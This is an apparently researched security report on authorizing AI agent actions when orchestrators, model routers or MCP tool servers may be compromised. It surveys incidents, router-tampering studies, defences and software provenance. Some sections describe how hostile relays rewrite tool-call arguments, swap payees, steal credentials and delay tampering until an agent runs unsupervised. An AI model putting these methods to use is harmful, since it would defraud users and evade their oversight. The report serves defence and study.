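# Authorizing AI agent actions end to end when orchestration layers may be compromised

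## The path of an agent's request and what the endpoint can check

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a message, changing a record or paying a bill, and other software carries them out. The agent's request passes through relays, which are components that could read or change it before it reaches the endpoint. The endpoint is the system that carries out the action, such as a payment service, a mail server or a database. Authorization is end-to-end if the endpoint can check for itself that a person authorized the action, even if an attacker controls a relay.

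Many relays are tool servers, programs that offer actions to an agent and call the outside system on its behalf. Agents commonly find and call them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that perform actions. They argue that security analysis should centre on the tool call, because that is when a model's plan takes effect outside the model.

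### One payment, relay by relay

Suppose a person tells an agent to pay a 480-euro invoice from a supplier, Moreau Printing. An attacker has taken over the tool server that connects the agent to the payment service.

The instruction goes first to the orchestrator, the relay that runs the agent's loop, chooses tools and hands tasks to other agents. In MCP, this application is the host. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, handles the user's authorization decisions and opens a separate connection to each tool server. The orchestrator can therefore read everything. It holds a key for the model router and an access token that a separate authorization server issued for the payment tool server.

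The orchestrator queries a language model to find out what to do next, often through a model router. Developers use routers to manage keys, reduce cost, switch between models and fall back on another when one fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router recognises the caller by a credential the router issued, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. The router can read the prompt, the tool descriptions, the results of earlier tool calls and any secrets they contain. The model's answer comes back by the same route as a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here the arguments are the payee's name and account number, the amount, the currency and the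 invoice number.

The orchestrator passes the tool call to the tool server. MCP gives a server only the context it needs, so this one receives the arguments and the access token but not the conversation. It also holds its own token for the payment service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a tool server to forward the token it received from the agent's side and requires it to use a separate one at the outside service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives sound reasons for this rule: a forwarded token could bypass rate limits and other controls, and the outside service's logs could show the wrong source. But the rule also means that the tool server writes the final request and authenticates it with its own credential.

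In the example, the server replaces the account number at this point and leaves the amount and the invoice number unchanged. The payment service sends 480 euros to the attacker. The server then returns a success message naming Moreau Printing, and the orchestrator displays that message to the person. MCP's isolation of servers from the conversation does not prevent the attack, because the attacker needs only the arguments.

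### Encryption between neighbours

Each link in this chain normally runs over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption behind "https" addresses, which stops outsiders from reading or altering traffic between two machines. But TLS protects only one connection at a time. *HTTP Message Signatures*, an internet standard (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), points out that the path from client to application may consist of several independent connections. Each relay ends one connection and starts another. A model router decrypts the client's session and opens a new one to the provider, so the whole exchange is in plain text inside the router. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) adds that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. An agent therefore cannot tell whether the tool call it received is the one the model produced.

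*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) analyses the same weakness in networks, using the example of a program that moves a file from computer A to computer B. Errors may damage the file when A reads it from disk, when software copies the data between buffers, when the network carries it or when B writes it to disk. A designer could reinforce every step, or have B read back the stored copy, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and return it to A. A then compares it with the checksum of the original and starts again if the two differ. Even a perfect network removes only one of the threats, so the program needs this final check anyway. Once it has the check, a more reliable network no longer affects correctness. The end-to-end argument is that only the applications at the two ends have the knowledge to implement such a function completely.

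Their real example resembles the invoice case. At M.I.T., gateways joined several local networks, and the system verified a checksum on each hop between them. Programmers assumed this made transmission reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time it corrupted an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

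Saltzer and colleagues still saw uses for protection on each link. It can improve performance, and network-level encryption can keep data from leaking out of a system, which is a different job from checking a user's access rights. TLS still stops outsiders from reading or altering the payment request, though the relays can do both.

The analogy is imperfect in two ways. The M.I.T. gateway was faulty, but a hostile one could alter the file and then send A the checksum that A expects. Also, both ends of a file transfer are programs, while in the invoice example one end is a person, who has to rely on a device to compute a checksum. If the orchestrator runs on the person's laptop, the attacker may control that device too.

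### The attacker's powers and the basic terms

The analysis of the payment assumes that a compromised relay can read, change, drop or invent messages and use every credential it holds. It also assumes that the endpoint is honest, meaning that it performs its checks correctly and carries out exactly the request it accepts.

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) use a very similar model in *I-HITL*, a study of human approval for agent actions. They assume that a hostile agent fully controls the platform between a person and an honest service. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and that the attacks in their own experiments succeeded without it, but they justify it by arguing that agents are becoming part of every kind of computing platform and have already escaped from sandboxes. Xie and colleagues assume only that the router's operator is hostile, and treat the provider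 and the model as honest. Results from the two models are therefore not interchangeable, since a defence proved against a hostile router may do nothing about a hostile tool server.

No design can force a hostile relay to deliver a message. Xie and colleagues accept that a router's host may make a request fail, and aim only to prevent the host from altering a response and having it accepted as a success. The equivalent for the invoice is that the supplier may go unpaid, but nobody else receives the money.

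Four terms from security engineering recur in every proposed defence. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization decides whether that party may have the requested action carried out. A hash is a short value computed from data. Changing even one digit of an account number changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and verification fails if the message has changed.

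Whether a signature helps with the invoice depends on who made it and what it covers. If the tool server signs the altered request with its own key, the signature still verifies. Because legitimate intermediaries routinely rearrange parts of web messages, the scheme that Backman and colleagues standardised lets the signer choose which components to protect, and changes to the rest leave the signature valid. The scheme protects the body of a message only through a hash of the body, which the signer has to include. A signature over the request's address and date alone would let the attacker change the payee.

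Replay means re-sending a message that was valid the first time. A tool server could submit the genuine payment twice without changing it, and Moreau Printing would receive 960 euros. The usual protection is a nonce, a value used only once. The sender includes it in the signed message, and the recipient refuses any message whose nonce it has already accepted. The 1984 paper explains why this check belongs at the endpoint. A network can discard duplicates it created itself, but if an application issues the same request twice, the two look like different messages to every system between the endpoints.

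### What the payment service receives

The payment service in the example receives a token and a request over an encrypted connection from the tool server. The token is typically a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. The service can check that the right authority issued the token for use at this service, that it has not expired and that it permits payments. It can also check that the request is correctly formatted and that the amount is within the account's limit. All of these checks give the same result whether the account number in the request belongs to Moreau Printing or to the attacker.

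Improving ordinary tokens reduces the problem but does not let the service verify the payee. Short lifetimes make a stolen token less useful, but the compromised server is the token's legitimate holder and does not need to steal it. Some tokens also require the sender to prove control of a key, which the server has. Surapani and colleagues trace the gap to what tokens express. A permission such as "send email" does not specify the task, the recipient, the limits on content or the chain of delegation behind the request. The service can therefore authenticate the request but has no evidence to determine whether the person paying authorized that particular payment.

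MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 made six changes to authorization, but none of them ties a request to the words the person typed. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) reviews the changes and finds no fundamentally new concept among them. Clients must now, for example, check which authority issued an authorization response whenever the response names one, and must keep their credentials tied to the authority that issued them. The changes make it harder to mistake one authority for another, which is useful in a system with many servers. Shortly before the revision, *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* (TechInformed, 2026) reported that the protocol, as then specified, could not itself enforce consent or tool safety and left both to whoever builds the hosts, clients and servers. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) listed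 gaps that developers must close before anyone uses MCP in security-critical settings.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misapplies authority it legitimately holds. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

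Hardy considers and rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to the directory that held the billing file, but someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who started it, without being able to specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call to switch between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for a file he is allowed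 to write to. He can't pass one for the billing file because he has none.

Agents bring the problem back on a larger scale. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an outsider's text requesting a payment. The orchestrator hands that request to a finance sub-agent without the restriction to reading, and the payment tool, presented with a valid credential, pays. Every relay in this story is honest. (MCP's own documents use "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a flaw in which a tool server obtains access to an outside service on the strength of consent the user gave earlier to a different client.)

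The compromised server in the Moreau Printing example is hostile rather than confused. The payment service would have difficulty telling the two cases apart, because in both a caller with real authority asks for something the person did not want. Hardy's remedy covers both only if the permission is as narrow as the task. A hostile server could choose the payee if it held a capability for "payments", but not if the capability were for "480 euros to this account".

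### Four answers

Xie and colleagues would make the relay trustworthy by having hardware certify which code handles the request before the client releases any data. Surapani and colleagues, in the tradition of Hardy, would narrow what a relay's credentials can do each time one component delegates to another. Breckenridge and colleagues would have a person approve the exact action through a device outside the agent's control, so that the endpoint accepts only approvals the person gave. Liu and colleagues evaluate, among other defences, an append-only log, which nobody can rewrite without detection.

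## Recorded compromises of tool servers and model routers

Between September 2025 and December 2026, attackers used tool servers and model routers to steal email, credentials and cryptocurrency. They often took credentials from a relay, which let them send their own requests. None of the best-documented incidents exactly matches the Moreau Printing example, in which a tool server changes the payee of a payment that a person requested, but in both cases the request reaches the endpoint with a valid credential.

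### Mail copied to a stranger

In September 2025 an outside developer published a tool server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of software packages. It was an altered copy of a tool server maintained by Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. From that version on, the server sent the developer a hidden copy of every email.

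ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports estimates from Koi Security, which found the package, of 1,500 downloads a week and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. The email figure is rough because a download count does not show how many copies were used. The developer deleted the package from npm when Koi made contact, but this did not protect organisations that had already installed it.

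Like any mail tool, the server had the text of each message and the customer's permission to send it. The mail service received a correctly formed request with one extra recipient. Hidden copies are an ordinary feature of email, so the service could not have detected the theft by checking a single request on its own. If it had compared mail across customers, it might have noticed the same unfamiliar address in messages from many unrelated senders. It could have refused the first message only if it had also received the sender's approval listing the recipients.

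### Credentials held by hosted tool servers

Smithery is a registry of tool servers that also hosts many of them for their developers. In June 2025, researchers at the security firm GitGuardian found a flaw that exposed one of Smithery's administrative credentials. The credential gave access to an account with 3,243 applications, most of them hosted tool servers, and allowed its holder to run commands on any of them. As a demonstration, the researchers recorded traffic to one server and found a client's key for a search service.

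They reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and completed the fix on 15 June. *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* (French, 2025) also reports no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw, so the figure of 3,000 counts exposed servers rather than known victims. If an attacker had taken the keys and used them, the services behind those servers would have received valid keys. GitGuardian adds that most tool servers rely on such long-lived keys, which are hard to restrict and give a thief more time to use them.

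An attacker took credentials at Mittwald, a German web host. Mittwald ran a tool server that let customers connect AI assistants to mStudio, its control panel. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reproduces the timeline that the managing director, Robert Meyer, published on the company's blog. The attacker first tested a flaw in the tool server on 21 October 2026 and exploited it on 27 October. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November and switched the server off. It counted 56 compromised customer projects.

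The attacker read session tokens, which a service issues after a customer logs in. They are bearer tokens, and *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) points out that a thief who holds one needs neither the password nor the second factor. Each token gave access to every project its owner could reach, which for an agency can include many clients' websites. Mittwald revoked all the tokens and blocked customers' API keys as a precaution.

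The attacker's requests to mStudio looked like those of a logged-in customer. Mittwald took eight days to notice, even though it ran both the relay and the endpoint and so was unusually well placed to do so. According to Meyer, the attacker had disguised the access attempts and carried out diversions. A separate company running the endpoint would have had only the evidence from its own systems.

As of mid-November, Mittwald had not described the flaw or said whether it lay in its own code or in an MCP library. It was telling customers individually whether the attacker had retrieved files, databases or mailboxes. Attackers struck again overnight from 11 to 12 November, but through the company's website, so that attack is not evidence about tool servers. Meyer believes the original attacker used AI tools, because only seconds passed between some steps. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack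 exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, notes that the company offered no other evidence, and ordinary scripts are fast too.

### Two malicious releases of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives software a single interface to many model providers. A team that runs its own copy does not have to trust a third party's router, but it puts all its provider keys in one place and depends on whoever publishes the gateway's code.

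On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package on PyPI, the main registry of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Their code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and other secrets from the machine it ran on and sent them to an outside address. FutureSearch, which first alerted PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that someone used the project owner's account to close the public report of the problem and that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

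Even forty minutes can expose many systems, because they install the newest version of a package automatically. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because it fixes the exact version of everything it includes. Anyone who installed from the source code on GitHub was also unaffected. The attacker had not changed that code, so even a careful review of it would have found nothing. LiteLLM believes the compromise originated in Trivy, a security scanner that it ran in its release process.

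In its statement on this incident, LiteLLM reported stolen secrets and did not mention any altered tool calls. Liu and colleagues cite the incident as large-scale tampering with tool calls because malicious code inside a gateway can rewrite everything that passes through it, but this shows only what the attacker could have done. If someone later used a stolen credential to access a cloud provider or database, the login would have looked valid, though perhaps it would have come from an unfamiliar address.

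LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stricter checks, and began signing its container images. On 21 October 2026, the new process built, signed and published another malicious version, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged two days later in its root-cause analysis. The malware again stole credentials, and it also loaded tools for controlling the machine remotely. It reached the public container images, which had been safe in March. Only the private release for enterprise customers was unaffected. Because the company's own process had signed the malicious release, customers could not rely on the signature to reject it.

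Gateways can also expose credentials through ordinary bugs. In March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed that one of its features could write callers' authorization headers, including keys, into logs that other staff could read. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) reviews eleven later security advisories for LiteLLM. One concerns a flaw, fixed in August, that let any authenticated user make the gateway send its provider keys to a destination the user chose.

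On 2 September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in LiteLLM's MCP support to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) describes this as the catalogue's first MCP entry. On the same day, eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that Wiz, a cloud-security firm, had recorded live attacks on decoy gateways and tool servers, including credential theft. Attacks on decoys show that attackers are searching for these systems, but not how many real ones they have entered.

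### Fake tool servers and swapped payment addresses

The incident closest to the invoice example involved two fake tool servers on GitHub, which the security firm Apiiro reported in late November 2026. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes them as posing as helpers for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. On Windows computers, they installed malware that stole data and, when the user copied a cryptocurrency address, replaced it with one of 23 others.

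Those 23 addresses had received about $49,900 at mid-November prices. That figure does not measure what victims of the fake servers lost. Some of the money may have come from an earlier campaign that Apiiro linked to the servers, which spread the same data-stealing program by other means. Apiiro published no victim count.

These servers held no credential for a payment service and did not need one, because they ran on the user's computer with the user's permissions. In Apiiro's test, the malware started before the agent had called any tool, so a prompt to approve each tool call would have come too late. The payment network received a valid transfer that the owner had initiated, but with the wrong payee address. The network could not have detected the fraud from the transfer itself, and a signature from the owner would not have helped if the owner had signed the substituted address.

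Popularity on GitHub did not protect developers either. Apiiro ran 54 searches that a developer might make, and one of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of them. Of the 1,319 accounts that had endorsed, copied or commented on the repositories it measured, 1,222 appeared to belong to a batch created automatically.

### A test of 428 model routers

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tried to measure how likely a router is to be hostile, which incident reports cannot show. They bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from independent online shops, and collected 400 free routers from public communities.

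Crosley describes the procedure from the paper's full text. The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent to it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps malicious code from doing harm outside it. The agent worked on realistic tasks that required it to run commands, install packages and change files. The researchers executed every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent then reviewed anything suspicious.

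The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call to use an attacker-controlled command or software package. One paid router and eight free ones did so, about 2 percent of the total. To detect theft, the researchers sent their own monitored credentials through the routers. Someone later used cloud credentials that had passed through 17 of the free routers, and one free router emptied a cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50.

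The counts for the sampled routers are probably too low, because other routers may have been waiting for conditions that the tests never produced. One of the nine behaved normally for its first 50 requests. Another altered tool calls only for certain programming projects, and only when the agent appeared to be running without human approval. However, the count of 17 does not necessarily mean 17 dishonest operators. Routers often forward requests to other routers, and the customer configures only the first, so a thief could have been further along the chain.

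The study also provides little evidence on whether paying for a router makes it safer. One of the 28 paid routers was bad, and even if the 28 had been a random sample, which they were not, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere between 0.1 and 18 percent. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the free ones were largely built on two open-source templates. The researchers excluded enterprise and invitation-only services, so a bank that reaches its models through a large cloud company's gateway can't estimate its own risk from these figures.

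To test whether agents would notice tampering, Liu and colleagues built their own hostile router and sent 1,000 requests per type of attack through each of four agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent's own computer was the endpoint in these tests because it carried out the commands. None of the programs checked whether the response was the one the model had produced. In the injection tests, at least 99.6 percent of the altered tool calls arrived in a valid format. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the resulting action, so the rate of successful attacks could be lower.

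Two further experiments looked at how traffic reaches relays that users did not choose. The researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that router operators use, and strangers ran 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process) through it. They also set up poorly secured decoy relays, which other people then built into their own routing chains. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was executing tool calls without asking for approval. Users could not see that their requests were passing through the decoys, and a hostile owner could have changed the commands their agents ran.

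### Three defences on the agent's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can install without help from a model provider. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unlisted sites or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. An append-only log records requests and responses for later investigation. The researchers generated all the attack samples with their own scripts.

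| Defence | Altered commands | Substituted packages | Attacks that wait for a condition | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | recorded only | recorded only | recorded only | none, as it blocks nothing |

The researchers consider the gate the strongest defence that developers can deploy immediately. But a simulated attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time, so they recommend it only as a coarse filter for obvious risks. Crosley also notices an inconsistency in the paper. It describes the gate in one place as checking only websites, but the version with the perfect score also had a list of permitted packages. By Crosley's reading, a gate without that list would miss substituted packages.

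Screening performs worse than the table suggests if developers tolerate few false alarms. With the threshold set to allow a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it caught 43.5 percent of altered commands and almost no substituted packages. The researchers see it as a way to decide which tool calls a person should review first. The log takes up about 1.26 kilobytes per entry and helps establish afterwards which sessions and credentials a hostile router reached.

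*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* similarly reports that neither of the two client-side approaches tested on 400 malicious samples was robust. One of them had a second language model review each tool call over a connection that bypassed the router, and its effectiveness depended heavily on the choice of model.

These defences inspect only the tool call that arrives and have no original to compare it with. They check commands for signs of malice, but many fraudulent actions have none. In the Moreau Printing example, only the account number is wrong, so a gate based on a list of websites and packages would let the payment through.

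Liu and colleagues therefore want model providers to sign their responses. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool, its arguments and a nonce from the client, and the agent would verify it before acting. This would expose a router that rewrites a tool call, but not one that only copies secrets, because the router reads those before the provider receives anything. It also would not protect the invoice payment, which the tool server alters later.

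### Twenty relays with no confirmed injection

A later study was more reassuring about injection. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 services that resell access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They requested code and installation instructions, ran automated checks for suspicious packages, commands and addresses, and examined every match themselves. They confirmed no cases of injection in 3,332 responses.

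The result is compatible with that of Liu and colleagues because Wu and colleagues left out much of the market that the earlier study had sampled. They accepted only services with an English interface, public prices and payment by card or PayPal. They also sent single, harmless requests, which might not have triggered a router that waits for 50 requests, a valuable credential or an unsupervised agent before tampering. If the responses were independent, zero cases in 3,332 would still be consistent with an injection rate of up to about 0.09 percent. Many responses came from the same service, so they were not independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

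The researchers did find four relays that returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. An agent that trusted its relay to respect the setting might have carried out those calls. None of the four did it again when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, so a developer who tested a relay only once could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. Either they had added text to the prompt or they were counting differently, and a customer cannot tell which. The distinction matters for authorization because added text can influence which actions the model proposes. Where the researchers could check account balances, the charges followed the reported usage at the listed prices, and for one service this included the unexplained tokens.

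Wu and colleagues also compared the relays' answers to factual questions with those of the official models. They flagged differences at seven of the ten cheaper services and two of the other ten, but with so few services, the gap between the groups could be chance (p = 0.07). Changed instructions or settings could cause the same differences, so a flag does not prove that the relay used a different model. The method can also miss substitution. It flagged only 4 percent of simulations in which the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers sold as GPT-6 Astra's.

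Unintentional changes are also hard to notice. For six days in July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM rearranged part of each request that Claude Code sent through one of Amazon's interfaces. Customers still received correct answers. The only symptoms were less reuse of cached prompts and, for the teams that reported the problem, daily bills two to three times as high.

### Weaknesses in listed tool servers

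No study of tool servers is equivalent to the router study, in which researchers used each service and watched what it did. The largest survey, by OX Security, examined where servers are hosted. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article the survey's author contributed to The Hacker News, summarises it. OX collected 15,465 listings from five public registries and reduced them to 5,095 distinct hostnames, the internet names used to reach the servers.

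About 2.3 percent of the hostnames no longer worked. Six belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would take over the server's established name and receive requests from any agent still configured to use it. Another 0.45 percent, roughly 23, led through consumer tunnelling services, probably to personal computers. OX also found that none of the marketplaces vetted servers before listing them. Vetting the published code would have limited value for a remote server, because its operator can run code that differs from the public repository.

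OX gives most prominence to the 15.6 percent of hostnames outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. A server outside the United States may be local to a European or Asian company, and location alone does not show whether a server is hostile. Location matters mainly to organisations with rules about where their data may go.

OX sells security products and has an interest in alarming results, but more importantly, it counted weaknesses, not attacks. It reports no server that stole data or altered a request, and it does not say whether any agent still calls the six expired addresses. Registries also list many servers that hardly anyone uses and omit the private servers that companies run for their own staff. Mittwald is an established company that ran its tool server for its own customers, and nothing OX measured would have identified that server as a risk.

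## Signing the relay's code and proving which code is running

Several of these incidents began when people ran code that was not what they thought it was. If users could verify that a relay runs code that comes from an honest developer and that others have inspected, an attacker would find it much harder to change the payee on the Moreau Printing invoice. The payment service would not have to change anything, and nobody would have to approve each payment. Trustworthy relays would also protect secrets. Checks at the endpoint cannot do this, because a malicious router can copy a password out of a prompt before the endpoint receives any request.

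Code signing lets users check where a package came from before they install it, and attestation lets them check which code is running on a machine they do not control, such as a hosted router.

### From source code to a signed package

Suppose the developer of the payment tool server publishes a new version. The source code is on GitHub, which builds the package by running a script called a release workflow on its own computers. GitHub gives the running workflow a token that identifies it through OpenID Connect, a common identity standard. The workflow sends the token to Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, which issues a certificate tying a newly made key to that repository and workflow. *DiVerify* (2024), a paper on strengthening this kind of signing, describes the keys as short-lived and meant for a single signing. The developer therefore has no permanent signing key that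 could be stolen.

The workflow uses the key to sign the package's provenance, a statement of which source code and build process produced the package. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that provenance in the most common format names the source repository, the commit (the exact saved version of the source) and the workflow. The statement also contains the package's hash, so nobody can attach it to a different package.

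Before installing the server, the user's software should recompute the hash, verify the signature and check that the repository and workflow are the ones the user expects. The last check is essential because the developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the package and supplied accurate provenance that pointed to their own repository. A user who required provenance from Postmark's repository would have rejected the package.

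Many installers already compare each package with a hash stored in a lockfile, a list of the exact packages a project uses. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) argues that signatures are still necessary because the hash shows only that the package has not changed since the developer locked it, not that it was the right package in the first place.

Provenance is only as reliable as the system that produces it, so the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades build systems. Build Level 2 requires a hosted build platform and authenticated provenance, which, according to SLSA, prevent an attacker from forging provenance from a repository he does not control. Build Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot influence another and the code being built cannot reach the signing key.

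A compromise of axios, a popular JavaScript library, shows what provenance checks can catch. In March 2026 an attacker took over the main maintainer's npm account and published a malicious version. Endor Labs, a software-security firm, found that the project's GitHub workflow had published every legitimate release in that series. The attacker had published the malicious one by hand with a stolen token, and no commit in the project's repository matched it. Any tool that checked provenance would have flagged it immediately, according to VentureBeat (2026), but checking was optional and npm did not reject the package. Datadog Security Labs reports that for about three hours, anyone who installed axios without specifying a version received the malicious one.

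### What registries require and installers check

npm now generates provenance by default for packages that use trusted publishing from GitHub or GitLab. Under trusted publishing, the registry accepts an upload because of the workflow's identity, so the project does not need to store a long-lived token. PyPI also produces a signed statement by default for many projects that use trusted publishing, but Nesbitt points out that it records only who uploaded the file. It does not describe the build.

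npm is tightening its rules on who may publish. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) sets a target of around January 2027 for ending direct publication with tokens that skip two-factor authentication. Automated releases will then need trusted publishing or a maintainer's approval with a second factor. Since September, GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds, maintainers can approve such a waiting release only after a malware scan. These rules would make the axios attack harder, but they do not make provenance a condition of publishing.

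The official MCP Registry, which was in preview when it published the rules described here, lists tool servers but does not host their code. A publisher must prove control of a GitHub account or an internet domain, which then forms part of the server's name. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* also requires most packages to contain a marker with the server's name. The package requirements do not include a signature or provenance. The registry leaves security scanning to the package registries and other marketplaces.

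| Registry | Identity of the publisher | Signed evidence about the package | Check by the installer |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | npm account or approved workflow | Build provenance, automatic with trusted publishing from GitHub or GitLab | npm verifies signatures only if configured |
| PyPI | PyPI account or approved workflow | Record of the uploader, automatic for many projects with trusted publishing | Missing or incomplete in pip and uv |
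| MCP Registry | GitHub account or domain | None required | MCP clients check a hash for one package format, MCPB |

The MCP Registry's ownership check has failed. Before version 1.7.9, a publisher could list a server under their own name and link it to a container image they did not control, according to *CVE-2026-45781* in OSV, a database of software flaws. When the check works, it shows that the publisher controls the package, as postmark-mcp's publisher did.

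The last column of the table relies partly on an experiment by the security firm Trail of Bits. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, simulated an attacker who controlled a registry's web servers but not its signing keys, and tested whether 25 package managers would install malicious code that the attacker had inserted into popular packages. Only Go's package manager verified signatures by default. Six others could do so after extra configuration, nine had missing or incomplete checks, and nine had no signatures to verify. Lockfiles worked better, detecting the tampering by default in eleven of the 25 package managers, though nine of those needed an existing lockfile.

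Leaving the checks to individual users is unlikely to work. The developers of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, sign their container images and can attach provenance. But Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) acknowledges that few people verify the provenance, because they would need to know the correct builder, signing identity and repository for every project they use. It proposes that one trusted party do the checks and publish a signed summary. This would make verification practical, but users would depend on that party's judgment.

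### TanStack's valid provenance

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for building websites, in six minutes and with valid provenance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* cites a count by the security firm Socket that put one affected package at more than 12 million downloads a week. The malware stole credentials and spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

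The attacker ran code inside TanStack's real release workflow, extracted the token that identified the workflow, and used it to publish before it expired. A year earlier, GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) had promised credentials that "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". The attacker did not steal an npm token or forge a signature, and the provenance named the correct repository, workflow and build platform.

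Users who verified the packages' provenance would have accepted them. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* describes how the attack reached that company the same day, though outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the software it delivers to users.

StepSecurity, a firm that protects build systems, concluded that provenance shows which pipeline produced a package but not whether that pipeline behaved as intended. It described the TanStack provenance as valid at Build Level 3. SLSA agrees that the signatures were valid but says npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. The attack depended on an earlier run being able to leave altered files for the release build and on code inside the build being able to reach the signing identity, both of which Level 3 forbids.

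SLSA's explanation of the attack is convincing, and better isolation would have blocked this route. But the explanation is less reassuring for someone deciding whether to install a package, because if a firm that specialises in build security misjudged the level, most users cannot be expected to do better. Checking the builder's identity would not have helped, because the package came from the expected builder. SLSA says that once an attacker's code has run in a build, no policy applied to the resulting provenance can repair that build.

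On GitHub, a project currently reaches SLSA Level 3 by using a shared workflow, so the project's users have to trust whoever controls that workflow. According to SLSA, Level 3 also does not establish whether the source code was written with good intentions or whether the workflow's permissions are safe.

SLSA's other suggestions use evidence from outside the provenance. GitHub had marked both runs that published malicious packages as failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. An independent party could also rebuild each package from the same source on separate machines. If the project's builds are reproducible, meaning the same source always produces an identical package, a difference would reveal tampering during the build, but rebuilding would not reveal malicious code in the source. Debian and Fedora, two Linux distributions,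 already build packages on their own machines from source that vetted packagers upload.

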